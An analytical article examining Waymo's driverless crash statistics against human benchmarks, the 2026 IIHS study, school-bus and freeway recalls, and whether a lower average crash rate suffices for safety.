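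Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than human drivers would have had. At intersections there were 15 crashes, 96% fewer than the 404 human drivers would have had.

#### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

1. It takes the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there.
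2. For injury crashes, it allows for those that nobody reported to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. This multiplies the police figure by 1/0.68, or about 1.47.
3. It weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Without the second step, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two kinds of crash.

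The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate measures how often one of its own cars crashes, so the per-driver figure is the fair comparison. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using crashes per mile would understate the human rate by about 44%.

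Some differences between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark remain. Driving late at night is riskier, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and older cars. The age of the cars probably matters little, because an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million of its miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models.

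### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an outside check in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that operators had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris, leaving 736 crashes.

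Operators had to report even a scrape, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car without a driver. The comparison again leaves out freeways:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
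|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city accounts for this and gives 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67% lower, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the reduction.

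The Austin result is based on two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

The human crash rate in San Francisco is less certain. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains little of this gap. The institute's figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues also noticed a sudden change in the official mileage for San Francisco in 2024, which may be an error. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the city's weaker result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's injury rate was 90% below the human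 rate in its own comparison and 76% below it in the institute's, but the second figure is based on five crashes.

#### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity in the final sample, and Teoh and colleagues judged 308 of them too minor to report. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective, and Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* describes the filtering as statistical gymnastics. But the researchers would have had to be wrong about 139 of the 308 to bring Waymo up to the human crash rate.

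Of the reports on crashes that the researchers excluded as too minor, 16% mentioned some police involvement. A milder test is to add back that share of Waymo's excluded crashes, which would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

The injury figures have a different weakness, because fewer people can be hurt when the Waymo car is empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of these only damaged property, compared with 55% of those with someone on board. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injury crashes comes from empty cars.

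The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies says its members need credible figures on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A crash rate measures only how often crashes happen. A car that crashes a third as often but costs three times as much to repair each time would cost an insurer about the same in repairs.

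#### Operators that publish no mileage

Nobody can make the same comparison for other fleets, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and federal rules don't require it, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, a General Motors company that has since stopped operating driverless cars, and 10 for Zoox. These counts alone don't show how safe the fleets are, since ten crashes in 500,000 miles is 100 times the rate of ten in 50 million.

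The reports show that 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report, against 18% of Waymo's. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so an operator could lower its figure by having more minor crashes.

### Fatal crashes

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of highly automated cars in the reports for July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes.

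The best-known death was in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who was the fallback, was looking at a phone.

A fallback can add to the harm, as it did in a non-fatal Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of the driverless car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, a normal minimal-risk manoeuvre, and dragged her underneath it.

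In other cases, the driverless car does little to cause the crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, and does not yet report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is now close to 272 million miles, which would be enough to show a death rate no higher than the national one only if there were no deaths in those miles.

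### A repeated fault inside a good average

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

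The first known case was on 22 September, shortly after Waymo rolled out the release widely. By 14 November, the company had received 12 citations for this behaviour, though no car hit anyone. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and formally declared a recall in December.

But some of the 23 incidents that the Austin school district documented came after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB is investigating incidents, including two from January 2026. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the correction had been adequate, since most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo installed the correction. The correction may still have had an effect, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two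 months and the period afterwards was probably longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

None of this appears in the crash rates, because there were no collisions. Even if ten children had been injured in separate crashes, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen from 183 to 193, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

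A monitor that estimates crash probability might not have helped either. The cars had detected the bus, but if no child was in view when a car set off, the estimate could have been very low. The rule exists because a child may step out from behind the bus.

Two other faults followed a similar pattern:

- **Flooded roads.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down, but might not stop. While it developed a permanent correction, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.
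- **Closed freeway lanes.** CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then issued two more recalls, for closed lanes and for junctions where police direct traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

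Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded any that had occurred.

### Why crashes from one fault are not independent

A human driver who misunderstands the school bus law endangers people near one car. When a software release handles that law incorrectly, thousands of cars get the error at once, and each is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

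Suppose a certain kind of crash happens ten times a year on average across a fleet. If these crashes are independent, the probability of a year without any is about one in 22,000, so a clean year would be strong evidence that the true average is lower. Suppose instead that the fleet gets one software release a year, and that one release in ten contains a fault that causes 100 such crashes, while the other nine cause none. The average is still ten a year, but nine years in ten are clean, so a clean year provides almost no evidence about whether the next release has a fault.

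The 79% to 85% interval for injury crashes assumes that crashes are independent. It is probably about right for past driving, because many of the crashes had separate causes. For example, Teoh and colleagues found that in 13 of Waymo's 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver had run into the Waymo. But the interval doesn't allow for a new fault in a future release. The feature behind the school bus incidents had been in the software before August 2025 without causing such incidents, so no amount of earlier driving would have revealed the problem.

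### Whether a lower average is enough

The argument for deployment is that people are being hurt now. Earlier in 2026, Waymo estimated that its cars, which drive over four million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state safety officials says people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record.

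This argument depends on driverless miles replacing average human-driven ones. Some robotaxi trips may replace a bus ride or a walk, and the cars drive empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. At Waymo's present injury rate, a reversal is unlikely, because its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

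Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, agree that a lower average matters but argue that it is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they treat safety as a set of constraints that a good average cannot offset. For example, a car should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. Under this view, passing a stopped school bus is unacceptable even if the fleet prevents hundreds of crashes elsewhere. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem.

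Waymo's crash data show no sign that its cars make other people safer by putting pedestrians or cyclists at greater risk. The company reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. But such totals can't show whether risk has risen for a group as small as children at bus stops.

American regulators already partly follow Koopman and Widen's principle. Waymo had to recall its software over behaviour that had caused no collision, and California restricted Waymo's cars despite their low average crash rate.

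The argument from averages is strongest when the choice is between the whole fleet and no fleet. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo only to stop operating near schools while children were arriving and leaving. Waymo declined because it believed its corrections were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have kept nearly all of the fleet's benefit and removed most of the risk from this fault, so the fleet's average crash rate is no argument against it.

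### What fleet totals cannot separate

A fleet's crash rate measures the crashes that still happen with every part of the system working. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could come from a driving policy that would have the same rate without a monitor, or equally from one that would have 67 if a monitor and fallback didn't prevent 99% of them. The second system would be much more vulnerable to anything that disabled the monitor. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help in unusual situations, and the crash totals don't measure how much that help contributes.

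Crash records show only part of the harm from needless takeovers. Waymo counts only crashes in which its own vehicle is touched. If a Waymo brakes for no reason, the crash counts when the car behind hits it, but not when that car stops in time and is hit by a third. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so this rule keeps the comparison fair, but it hides some of the crashes that a bad fallback would cause. The crashes that are counted are reassuring. In the institute's study, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

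Crash totals from cities where the system already drives also do not establish how it will behave elsewhere. None of the five cities has much snow. Teoh and colleagues say their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Each new city also starts with too few miles to judge, which is why Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison in its September 2025 release notes.

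Waymo's table now includes Atlanta, where it shows 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars had none there in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no such crashes.
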